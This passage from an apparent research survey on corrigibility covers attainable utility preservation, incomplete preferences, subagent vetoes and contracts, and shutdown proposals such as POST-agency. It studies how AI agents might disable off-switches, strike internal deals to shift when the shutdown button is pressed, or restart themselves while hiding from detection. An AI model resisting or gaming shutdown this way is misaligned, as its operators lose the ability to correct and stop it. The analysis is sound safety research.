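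A commenter objected that the argument fails in law enforcement and warfare, where each subgoal has to withstand opponents who are trying to defeat it. Someone doubted this, because a plan against an adversary doesn't obviously need more side effects than other plans. The commenter answered that attempts to destroy hostile opponents have historically done enormous damage. A bomb destroys whatever is near its target too. It also helps to be less predictable and less trusting with an adversary, whereas the chefs owe each other predictability and trust. An agent that defends property has to obstruct thieves, so it can't be considerate to everyone.

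Another commenter thought the reasoning fails once one agent has a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody else's goals can then constrain it. The objection holds if the agent respects property only to avoid retaliation. Wentworth and Lorell want that respect to be part of how the agent's goals work, so that greater strength wouldn't remove it. The proposal then depends on whether anyone can build such goals and whether they would last.

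### Without a goal at the top

One commenter pictured goals as points in a diagram, with an arrow from each goal to any goal it serves. A terminal goal has no arrow leaving it, so if an agent has no terminal goals, its arrows must form loops. In the simplest case, the agent wants A in order to get B and B in order to get A. A video game player who kills monsters to gain experience, and wants experience to get better at killing monsters, is in a similar loop, although the commenter thinks that in people a basic desire such as achievement lies underneath. The commenter wasn't sure the idea had merit. It is coherent, but it also allows an agent that gathers energy to build robots and builds robots to gather energy.

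Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove a result about a related mistake, rewarding a means as if it were an end. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, enters a preparatory state with a reward of −1 per step, and from there reaches a goal before returning to the wait. Suppose the wait takes 100 steps on average and the goal has a reward of 20. A full round takes 102 steps and yields 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers set the preparatory state's reward to 1 because it leads to the goal. A full round then yields about 0.21 per step, but staying in the preparatory state yields 1. The agent stays there forever, and under the correct rewards it gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

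They prove that even slight confusion between means and ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only their three-state example, but the confusion can easily arise in practice. For example, if Alice dislikes vegetables but eats them for her health, a system that learns from her choices may infer that she likes them.

Wentworth and Lorell don't propose rewarding means in this way, since the instrumental goals they describe keep their constraints. But the reason to leave the preparatory state is the goal worth 20. An instrumental goal normally gets its stopping point from the goal it serves, so a mind with only instrumental goals would need to get one from somewhere else.

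One reply in the discussion suggests a possible substitute for the missing goal. The agent would act as though the other subagents around it were also working towards its terminal goal, without needing to know what that goal was. It would then treat the taxi driver like a fellow chef. But a capable agent will be able to tell that he isn't one, so its designers would have to make it keep treating him that way anyway.

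### Attainable utility preservation

A commenter noticed that the proposal resembles *attainable utility preservation*, an older method for discouraging side effects. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the problem that designers may give an agent the wrong goal and find out only after it has broken something. The paper's agent pursues its main goal but is penalized for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

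Let *Qᵢ(s, a)* be how much the agent could get of auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and pursued that goal as well as possible afterwards. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing, and *R(s, a)* for the ordinary reward. The agent then maximises the long-run total of an adjusted reward:

Penalty(*s, a*) = Σᵢ |*Qᵢ(s, a)* − *Qᵢ(s, ∅)*|

Adjusted reward = *R(s, a)* − λ · Penalty(*s, a*) / Σᵢ *Qᵢ(s, ∅)*

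The number λ sets how much the penalty matters. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and if the agent does nothing, it could still get 6 of one and 4 of the other. A shortcut to its main goal is worth 1 but pushes a crate into a corner, which changes these values to 1 and 5. If we treat the shortcut as a single action, the penalty is 5 + 1 = 6, or 0.6 after dividing by 10. With λ at its default of 0.67, the shortcut scores about 0.60. A slower route around the crate is worth 0.9 and changes only the first value, to 5.5. It scores about 0.87, so the agent takes it.

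The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would get the agent switched off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would permit this, and in Turner and colleagues' experiments the version that penalised only losses disabled the switch. The full version, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its surroundings, passed all five of their tests in small grid worlds, where it also avoided trapping a crate and bumping into a person.

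The experiments give some support to the claim that many goals have the same requirements. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to produce careful behaviour. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that an agent with a single random auxiliary goal avoided many side effects in larger environments. But these are simulated worlds with far fewer kinds of goals and agents than a city, so the experiments are weak evidence about whether the taxi driver would be safe.

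The method fails in several ways. A version that didn't plan ahead disabled the off-switch because it compared only one step of action with one step of inaction. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seems to change very little. An agent could also exploit a helper. If it can build one without changing its own abilities much, it can then do nothing, which always has a penalty of zero, while the helper acts without restriction.

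The main problem for outsiders is that attainable utility preservation doesn't directly protect their abilities. As *Be Considerate* (2021) points out, it protects the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. The agent receives no penalty for ruining the taxi driver's day if it could still achieve every goal on its list. *Be Considerate* also discusses methods that consider others, including a reward for preserving a human's "empowerment", roughly the human's control over what happens next.

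Protecting its future options can lead an agent to interfere with people. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, studied an agent that is rewarded for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This gives it a reason to stop others from doing anything irreversible. For example, it might stop a customer from eating a cake because it could later have to serve that cake. The researchers' remedy is to ignore future tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy, such as doing nothing. They show that in deterministic environments, where chance plays no part, this removes the incentive to interfere.

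### Paralysis and the missing principal

The choice of λ illustrates Harms's worry that constraints either cripple an agent or give way. With λ lowered to 0.1 in the crate example, the shortcut scores 0.94 and the slower route about 0.90, so the agent traps the crate. With λ above 1, the agent may never finish its job. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every auxiliary goal, so the adjusted reward for success was 1 − λ. At a λ of 1.2, this is −0.2, and the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

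Some values of λ in between are workable, but somebody has to find them. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ gradually until the agent behaves effectively, so a person has to watch and decide when to stop. Prices also reduce the danger of paralysis, as they did with the renovation, and Harms accepted that prices made hard constraints less likely in practice. But someone still has to judge the cases that no price covers. Harms would have a corrigible agent take those cases to its principal, whereas an agent that is equally considerate to everyone has nobody in particular to ask.

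*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of attainable utility preservation but keeps a human principal. The agent has five separate scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large effects and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. In his one-step model, waiting for the human's decision is always the best policy when waiting is possible. The human can then settle doubtful cases that would otherwise depend on the penalty for large effects.

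How well this works depends on the human. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet his corrigibility conditions and still do more harm than good, and his guarantee of a net benefit assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever letting it act would be worse. Still, he specifies who decides, which Wentworth and Lorell do not. Given the original meaning of "corrigible", that omission seems a decisive reason to call their agent considerate instead. Harms thought their idea might be most useful as a source of rules of thumb or training data for corrigible agents that do have a principal.

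### Managed and unmanaged subagents

The essay *managed vs unmanaged agency* replaces the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals with one based on whether the agent controls its subprocesses. Suppose an agent wants caffeine and starts a subprocess to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides to have tea. A managed subprocess would stop pursuing coffee, while an unmanaged one might push the agent to go to a coffee shop or sabotage the tea.

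A managed subagent works within limits set by its manager, which can modify it without its consent. An unmanaged subagent controls changes to its own thinking and can resist pressure. Most cases fall between these extremes. On this account, the coffee subprocess gives way because something above it can sandbox it, inspect it or shut it down. Coffee being only a means to caffeine isn't enough to make the subprocess give way. This usefully corrects the restaurant argument, in which the chefs hold back because of the kind of goal they have. If there is no terminal goal at the top, it is unclear what would manage the subagents.

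A commenter who connected the essay with Wentworth and Lorell's proposal suggested that many parts could manage one another without an agent above them, except perhaps one that emerges from their cooperation. That would put some constraints on a loop of goals. But if each part can stop the others, they need a rule for settling disagreements, as Builder and Wrecker did. They also have no obvious reason to let an outsider take part.

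*managed vs unmanaged agency* proposes trust as an alternative. The parent process can select subagents that already value honesty, transparency and corrigibility, and then leave them alone. The essay's author has the impression, unsupported by measurement, that closely managed subagents are often weaker because the measures that block a few bad actions also block many useful ones. If this is correct, it also creates a danger, because unmanaged AI systems would tend to outmanoeuvre managed ones. Selecting for trust could protect outsiders better than management by the other parts does, since a part that values honesty in general may be honest with strangers. But corrigibility is then something the parent selects for rather than a result of having instrumental goals.

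### What an instrumental goal would be in mathematics

Wentworth and Lorell say that the main theoretical task is to find the "type signature" of an instrumental goal. In programming, a type signature describes what a function takes in and gives back. A utility function takes in an outcome and gives back a number. An instrumental goal also has to include its constraints, which depend on other subgoals that may not exist yet. Once they have a candidate definition, they want to show that it is the only right one, for instance by deriving it from a few simple requirements.

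Nobody seems to have published such a definition, though some recent work comes close to parts of the problem. Hudson gives formal conditions for corrigibility as a property of goals, which Harms had found hard to picture. He calls a corrigible goal "interruptible" if the possibility of an interruption through a designated channel never changes which actions are best. That channel again gives someone the authority to intervene. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) observes that researchers have studied how instrumental goals emerge and how to limit them, but have largely left open what kind of thing they are. It offers a philosophical account of them as structural features to manage, but this is not yet a type signature.

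The training experiment that Wentworth and Lorell propose also seems to be untried in the form they describe. It would show whether a system learns to be considerate to the copies or other systems it works with. To find out whether the system is also considerate to outsiders such as taxi drivers, researchers would have to add an agent whose success doesn't benefit the system, let the system gain by getting in that agent's way, and see whether it still leaves the agent alone.

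## Parts that can veto each other: incomplete preferences

Parts that share no goal can still coexist if each can veto any change that would make it worse off. Together they behave like a single agent with *incomplete preferences*, meaning that the agent neither ranks some pairs of options nor considers them equally good.

We can tell a gap in someone's preferences from a tie by improving one option slightly. A person torn between becoming an accountant and becoming a musician will usually stay torn if the accountant's salary goes up by a dollar. If the two careers had been exactly equally good, the dollar would have settled the choice. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) note that such gaps are very common in ordinary life, although orthodox decision theory counts them as irrational and has no advice for people who have them.

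### A committee that must agree

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use the example of two friends, John and David, who share a pizza. These are their utilities for each topping:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The friends exchange their pizza for another only if neither objects. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. David would give up either of them for anchovy but John would not, so the pair leaves anchovy unranked against both. This isn't a tie, because if anchovy tied with both mushroom and pepperoni, those two would have to tie with each other, and the pair prefers pepperoni.

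In an earlier essay, *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that the reverse also holds. If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles, so that it never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then some committee of utility maximisers makes the same choices by unanimous agreement. The agent prefers B to A exactly when B is at least as good as A for every member and better for at least one. The smallest such committee has one member for each separate scale needed to reproduce the preferences. The number of scales needed is called the *order dimension*, and it is two for the pizzas.

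The result assumes that the agent knows what each choice leads to, and that it keeps what it has when a new option is unranked against it. Economists call a rule like this inertia. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), following the economist Truman Bewley, describes it as leaving a default option only for something the agent prefers. Wentworth left the case of uncertainty as an open conjecture. Nau had already given part of the answer in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, which showed that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty replaces the single expected utility with a set of them. But Nau's result is about preferences, and Wentworth wanted to derive the committee from the requirement that an agent not waste resources.

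Inertia makes the outcome depend on the starting point. If John and David hold either mushroom or anchovy and somebody offers them the other, they keep what they have. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where traders accept only deals that don't hurt them. They never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so what the market as a whole will buy depends on which traders got rich earlier.

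A veto is a limited form of correction between parts. David can stop what John is about to do, and John neither resists nor works around him. The veto also guarantees that no exchange leaves either of them worse off. This looks like a good way to avoid internal conflict, and in 2019 Wentworth thought that a committee of such parts wasted nothing.

### The missed pepperoni

Four years later he had changed his mind, and he credits the argument to Nate Soares, who was first author on *Corrigibility*. Suppose the friends hold a mushroom pizza. One stranger will give them anchovy for it, and another will later give them pepperoni for anchovy, but nobody offers pepperoni for mushroom directly. John vetoes the first exchange. If he had allowed it, David would have vetoed the second. They keep the mushroom pizza although both prefer pepperoni, so the vetoes prevent a Pareto improvement.

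A contract solves this. John promises not to veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David promises not to veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They end up with pepperoni, and each gains 1 unit of utility. The contract also completes their preferences as a pair, because they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Adding up their utilities gives the same order.

The contract doesn't always suit both of them. Suppose that on 20% of evenings they start with mushroom and can exchange it for anchovy, and on the other 80% they start with anchovy and can exchange it for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David loses his anchovy far more often than he gains any. Wentworth and Lorell propose drawing lots when the friends sign. In this case, John would certainly give up his veto, and David would have a one in four chance of giving up his.

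| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| David gives his up with probability ¼ | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

With the lottery, the friends eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces the mushroom. Since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, both gain.

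If David wins the draw and keeps his veto, the pair still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni. This is harmless, because the pair now ranks both toppings above mushroom and below sausage, so we can give them the same utility without contradiction. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* when some option is unranked against two others, one of which is preferred to the other. They claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain by a contract of this kind. If an agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, we can sort its options into groups whose members are unranked against each other, with everything in a higher group preferred to everything in a lower one. Such an agent already acts as if it maximised a utility function. A committee that keeps signing useful contracts should therefore end up as a single utility maximiser, unless bargaining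 breaks down.

The word "always" seems too strong. If the second stranger in the earlier example has only a 30% chance of turning up, John expects 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 from letting the first exchange through, which is less than the 2 he gets from mushroom. Drawing lots doesn't help, because the friends never start with anchovy and David has nothing to give up in return. The construction works only if there are evenings when they already hold anchovy and could exchange it for pepperoni. In the discussion, Wentworth acknowledged a corner case in which some trade has no chance of being offered, but thought it would matter less in a larger world with many opportunities to trade. That is plausible for a market, but less so for an agent that rarely faces the same kind of choice twice.

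Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as informal and list other difficulties. If the friends disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that suit both, although they might use bets or insurance instead. For the argument to work, the friends also have to plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Otherwise they would sometimes accept a worse pizza to exchange it later, and the contract would have to cover what each pizza is worth at each moment for later trades.

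The contract also has to be binding, because after the first exchange David holds anchovy, which he prefers to pepperoni, and he would now be happy to use the veto he gave up. John can sign only if he trusts David or if something prevents David from changing his mind. So the parts end their conflict by giving up some of their power to stop each other, and they need one another to keep their promises. If corrigibility between parts means that each lets the others halt what it is doing, then corrigibility causes the waste here, and the contract reduces that corrigibility.

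### A choice rule without vetoes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto rule. He had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk ending up with something worse than it could have had. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the best known of these, that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of the axioms is completeness, so the theorem doesn't show what an agent would lose by having incomplete preferences.

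Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule. The agent compares whole sequences of trades and discards any whose result is worse than another available sequence's on at least one utility function and better on none. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that foresees both strangers will discard the plan of keeping the mushroom, because it could get pepperoni. It will take the anchovy, and may then keep it or trade it for pepperoni. Either way, it avoids ending up with mushroom without having to rank anchovy against anything.

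This rule works better for a single agent with a gap in its preferences than for a committee. If the agent stops at anchovy, John ends up with 1 instead of the 2 he started with. The rule prevents results that are worse for everyone, but unlike the veto, it doesn't protect each member. John would need another reason to accept it, such as a promise that the next arbitrary choice will favour him.

Petersen (2023) proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a similar rule is safe in general. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had. Some money pumps are forcing, meaning the agent's preferences require it to take the loss, while others only allow it. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if neither kind works on it.

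The pizzas also illustrate a money pump that permits a loss without forcing it. Suppose an agent holding pepperoni is offered a trade for anchovy, and then a trade from anchovy to mushroom. If it treats each unranked pair as a free choice, it may accept both and end up with mushroom, which it likes less than the pepperoni it started with. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, prevents this. At every step, the agent considers the plans it can still carry out and keeps those that no other plan beats. Among these, it picks one that was not already worse than some plan available earlier. Because it considers earlier plans only when choosing among those it has kept, it never has to choose something it likes less than an alternative still open to it.

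If the agent knows its choices in advance, this works because its options only shrink as it moves along. A plan that nothing beats at the start therefore stays unbeaten, and the agent can always finish it. The tie-breaking condition stops the agent from switching to a plan that another option beat earlier.

Under uncertainty, Petersen proves the result for agents that plan afresh at every step, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He drops this condition for agents that reason backwards from the last choice. The proofs cover decision problems of any size, but they assume the agent has exact probabilities and no cycles in its preferences.

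Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore doesn't show that, in general, avoiding dominated choices means maximising utility. It still applies to agents that veto and don't look ahead. Thornley thought this created a dilemma for their position, because an agent that foresees a loss can avoid it, and one that doesn't is under no pressure to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell had mentioned a way around the dilemma. A designer, or a training process that penalises losses, could complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. Thornley accepted this, but pointed out that it helps only if some losses are more likely than others. Suppose such an agent chooses between two unranked options, A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Half the time, it could reach an improved A by choosing B first, and the other half, it could reach an improved B by choosing A first. The probability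 that it misses an improvement on its choice is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so training it to favour A or B would gain nothing.

### What counts as a dominated choice

Wentworth objected to the Caprice Rule mainly because a real agent doesn't know which trades it will be able to make. For example, when John and David decide about the anchovy, they may be unsure whether the second stranger will come. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble and compare gambles. This led to a dispute with another commenter about what it means for a choice to be dominated.

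Thornley illustrated the problem by scoring careers separately for love and money. An accountant gets 0 for love and 10 for money, an accountant with a small raise gets 0 and 11, and a musician gets 10 and 0. Someone choosing between these careers isn't sure how to trade love against money, so the weight on love could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remaining weight on money. She prefers one career to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range, so she can't rank the musician's career against either version of the accountant's.

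Now she can become an accountant for certain or accept a gamble with a 10% chance of the better-paid accounting job and a 90% chance of becoming a musician. The commenter counted a choice as dominated if some alternative turns out better in at least one situation and never turns out worse, treating results she can't rank as not worse. On this definition, choosing the accounting job is dominated. Thornley counts a choice as dominated only if the agent prefers the gamble that some other choice leads to. The gamble here averages 9 for love and 1.1 for money. With a weight of 0.6 on love, it scores 5.84 against 4 for the accounting job, and with a weight of 0.4 it scores 4.26 against 6. Since the accounting job scores higher with one weight and lower with the other, she has no preference between them, and neither choice is dominated on Thornley's definition.

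Thornley's strongest argument was that the commenter's definition leads in a circle. Imagine four options that depend on a coin flip:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Musician | Musician |
| 2 | Musician with a pay cut | Accountant with a raise |
| 3 | Accountant | Accountant |
| 4 | Accountant with a pay cut | Musician with a raise |

Option 1 beats option 2 on the commenter's definition, because it is better if the coin lands heads and the two are unranked if it lands tails. In the same way, option 2 beats option 3, option 3 beats option 4, and option 4 beats option 1, so every option is dominated. The table uses the same coin throughout, although the commenter suspected that Thornley was switching the situations between comparisons.

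The commenter reasonably objected that Thornley's definition relies too heavily on an agent's preferences about gambles. If those preferences could be anything, an agent could excuse nearly any choice by saying that it had no preference between the gambles. Thornley replied that they can't be anything, since a sensible agent will still prefer a gamble that is at least as good as the alternative in every situation and better in some. This rules out plainly wasteful choices, but it demands less than the commenter wanted.

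Petersen's definition resembles Thornley's, because a plan is dominated only if the agent strictly prefers another available plan. Wentworth and Lorell instead compare how often each result occurs, and look for a change that replaces some results with ones the agent prefers and leaves the rest unchanged. The lottery over pizzas is an improvement in this sense over what the veto rule produces. But an agent that follows Petersen's rule would already have taken any improvement it could foresee and strictly preferred.

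Incomplete preferences may cause other problems under uncertainty. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that two principles that look harmless conflict for a large class of incomplete preferences. Negative Dominance requires that an agent prefer one gamble to another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles survive when we mix both with the same third gamble.

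Suppose David and John form a committee in which either can veto a result, and they can flip a coin. If it lands heads, David gains 4 and John loses 2, and tails does the reverse. John would veto the first result and David the second, but both would agree to the flip because each gains 1 on average. The committee then prefers the gamble to the status quo although it prefers neither possible result to the status quo, which violates Negative Dominance. Members may therefore unanimously accept a risk even though one of them would try to block whichever result followed. This doesn't make the committee exploitable.

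### A gap around the off-switch

Thornley was interested in incomplete preferences as a way to solve the shutdown problem. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), Wentworth explains why a preference gap is attractive. While its shutdown button is unpressed, we want an AI system to pursue better results, so it should prefer an afternoon's work worth 8 to one worth 2. We also want it to use no resources to cause or prevent a press. If it rated every outcome on one scale, a shutdown would have to be about as good as both the work worth 2 and the work worth 8, which is impossible. Utility indifference, which balances the two goals so that a press changes nothing, has to hit an exact value each time, whereas a gap would persist if the work became more or less valuable.

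*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the current version of the proposal. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, ending when it shuts down. The agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. For example, it may prefer a ten-day life with more paperclips to a ten-day life with fewer, but no number of paperclips makes it prefer an eleven-day life to a ten-day one. Thornley wants the agent to allow shutdown even if its other preferences are badly wrong.

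Thornley defines a lack of preference between options as choosing between them at random, whereas Wentworth means that the agent won't give up either option to get the other. Thornley objects to rules that favour the status quo because some choices have no obvious status quo. But an agent that decided at random whether to let people press its shutdown button would not be safe, so his proposal needs more than random choice. He argues that, with some further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It would behave as though it were certain that it could not affect the chance of shutdown at any moment.

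Researchers can train this behaviour in simple settings. They give the agent a lower reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so that it has to vary them at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press buttons that lengthen the game. The agents came close to the best possible score both for collecting coins within each length of game and for giving each length an equal chance. The training results are encouraging, but these agents had little opportunity to make the kind of deal that John and David made.

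Other researchers arrived at incompleteness from a different starting point. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game between a person and an AI assistant. Each act in the game has two components: whether to shut down and what else to do. The paper requires, among other things, that preferences about either component not depend on preferences about the other.

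### Trammelling

*Trammelling* happens when a series of choices closes the gaps in an agent's preferences. Wentworth worries that it would happen to an agent with a gap in its preferences about its off-switch. In a simplified model of Thornley's proposal, he treats the agent as a committee of two. One member always prefers the button pressed, and the other always prefers it unpressed. Each cares about differences only among outcomes where the button is in the state it prefers. They veto each other's attempts to interfere with the button, so the agent doesn't touch it.

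But suppose the system works until evening unless someone presses the button at noon. An afternoon's work is worth 2 on slow days and 8 on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Its operators want to press the button on busy days, when a mistake would do the most harm. If the system leaves the button alone, it shuts down on half of all days and does work worth 2 on the others. It could instead provoke a press on slow days and prevent one on busy days. It would still shut down half the time, but its work on the other days would be worth 8. The first member of the committee loses nothing by this deal and the second gains 6, so they have reason to agree to it.

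One commenter on Wentworth's essay asked why this deal would be bad, given that the button is pressed as often as before. Another replied that the operators want to choose when to press it. Under the deal, the system shuts down when they want it to work and works when they want it to stop. The conflict between the parts had kept the operators in control of the button, so by ending it the parts harmed people outside the system.

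Thornley and Petersen both think this worry can be answered, in different ways. Thornley relies on a principle he calls Timestep Dominance. One option timestep-dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every possible time of shutdown, and higher for at least one. The agent must never choose a dominated option. Suppose that leaving the shutdown button alone yields a utility of 1 if the agent shuts down early and 3 if it shuts down late. Blocking the button lowers each of these utilities by 1, to 0 and 2, but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%. An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 from leaving the button alone and 1.8 from blocking it, so it blocks. An agent that obeys Timestep Dominance leaves the button alone, because doing so yields more whether shutdown comes early or late.

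Trammelling can turn a gap into a preference, but on Thornley's account it can't reverse a preference the agent already has. If resisting shutdown always uses up resources, the agent will already prefer not to resist, so there will be no gap for a deal to turn into a preference.

This seems right about plain resistance, but less so about the deal over slow and busy days. Suppose the deal uses up 1 unit of value a day. If the shutdown comes at noon, leaving the button alone is better, with a value of 0 against −1 for the deal. If it comes in the evening, the deal is better, with 7 against 2, because the system has picked which days it works. Neither option dominates the other, so Timestep Dominance alone doesn't forbid the deal. Thornley's answer needs some further reason why the agent wouldn't arrange to survive on the days when its work is worth most.

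Petersen argues instead that his rule closes few gaps. He distinguishes the options an agent may choose from the one it does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay to water. Similarly, an agent that picks one of several acceptable plans and carries it out hasn't acquired a new preference.

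A gap can close when the agent meets options it had never considered, because having passed up one option may require it to reject another. Petersen proves a limit on this. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. Its choice then always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. If the classes are shutdown times, for instance, the agent may learn to reject every plan except the best one for each time, but it still won't favour one time over another. The proof assumes that no chance events occur along the way, and Petersen left the case where they do for later work.

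Wentworth was not satisfied, because for the shutdown problem he cares about what the agent actually does. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. If the plan involves keeping the button unpressed, the agent will resist anyone who tries to press it, even though it could have picked another plan. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down. He thinks it keeps the agent from wanting to shift the chances of shutdown, while Thornley's other conditions have to ensure that the agent leaves the button alone.

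Another commenter raised a harder case, in which an agent can either stay in an unpressed state or pass through a pressed one to reach a better unpressed state. For example, it might arrange to restart itself later, then lie inactive for a while to avoid detection. An agent that foresees this and follows Petersen's rule will not settle for the original state, because it could reach the better one. Petersen pointed out that the rule still allows the agent to remain in the pressed state, so the gap hasn't closed. But the rule still leads the agent to enter the pressed state reliably, to keep the better option open, when its operators wanted it to leave the button alone.

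So Petersen's result protects the idea that a capable agent can have incomplete preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent's parts won't make deals at their operators' expense. Designers would have to forbid such deals separately and, if the agent can modify itself, ensure that the gap in its preferences lasts. Thornley argues in his 2025 paper that money pumps give an agent no reason to close a gap if it can make a plan and stick to it. Agents can certainly do this, even if some philosophers consider it irrational. But Thornley had earlier conceded that the agent may have no reason to keep the gap either. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, but one with no preference between X and Y loses nothing, by its present standards, if it comes to prefer X. He considered training agents to value their current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but wrote that he wouldn't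 want to rely on it.

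## Two agents that merge into one

The contract that John and David signed made them choose pizzas like a single utility maximiser. Two agents could go further by building a new agent to act for both of them and giving it everything they own. In *trade or merge?*, an early post on cooperation between AI systems, Wei Dai argued that this could work better than trade, because trading partners have to keep watching each other, whereas the makers of a new agent only have to check once, while building it, that it will pursue the goal they agreed on. Dai suggested a weighted average of the makers' utility functions as the goal, and thought that a whole society of AI systems might merge into one agent this way. Whether they would agree to merge depends on how the weighted average would affect each of them.

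### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, on two assumptions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The first assumption is that each member and the group as a whole satisfy the axioms of expected utility, including completeness and independence. The second is *Ex-Ante Pareto*: if, before the results are known, one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the theorem with as little mathematics as possible in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

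In their proof, Alice would like an apple and Bob a strawberry. Each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst fruit to 1 for the best, so the apple is worth *a* to Alice and the strawberry is worth *s* to Bob. The group's utility is 0 when both get the worst fruit. If only Alice's fruit varies, Bob is indifferent, so the group must rank gambles as she does. An apple for Alice and the worst fruit for Bob is therefore worth *wa* to the group, where *w* is a fixed weight. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and the worst fruit for Alice is worth *vs*, where *v* is also a fixed weight.

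Now compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives both people the fruit they want and tails gives both the worst fruit. In the second, heads gives Alice her apple and Bob the worst fruit, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Alice the worst fruit. Each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they want in both flips, so neither prefers one flip to the other, and the group must be indifferent too. The first flip is worth half of what the group assigns to the apple and strawberry together. The second is worth half of *wa* + *vs*. So the apple and strawberry together are worth *wa* + *vs* to the group.

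This comparison also rules out a concern for equal results. The first flip always treats Alice and Bob alike, while the second always disappoints one of them. If the group preferred the first flip for that reason, it would still choose the first even after the second became very slightly better for both, and so would choose a gamble that both like less. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to an AI system that serves a population. A system that does anything other than add up people's utilities, on some agreed scale, may make a choice that is bad for everyone.

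The result doesn't depend on the assumptions holding exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2025) proves that a group that slightly violates the Pareto conditions still has a utility function close to a weighted sum, differing from it by at most half the permitted violation. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026) again finds weighted sums when the members have incomplete preferences, provided the group also respects agreement among members who reserve judgment. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the members still have to bargain over them.

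### Dividing a cake

In March 2025, Ngo used an example to argue that weighted sums are a poor basis for a merger. Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and they value every slice equally. Suppose there are 10 slices and the merged agent weights Alice's utility at 0.6 and Bob's at 0.4. Giving Alice *x* slices then scores 0.6*x* + 0.4(10 − *x*), or 4 + 0.2*x*, so she gets all ten. If we swap the weights, Bob gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every division scores 5 and the agent is indifferent, so even a tiny incentive could make it take all of one person's cake and give it to the other.

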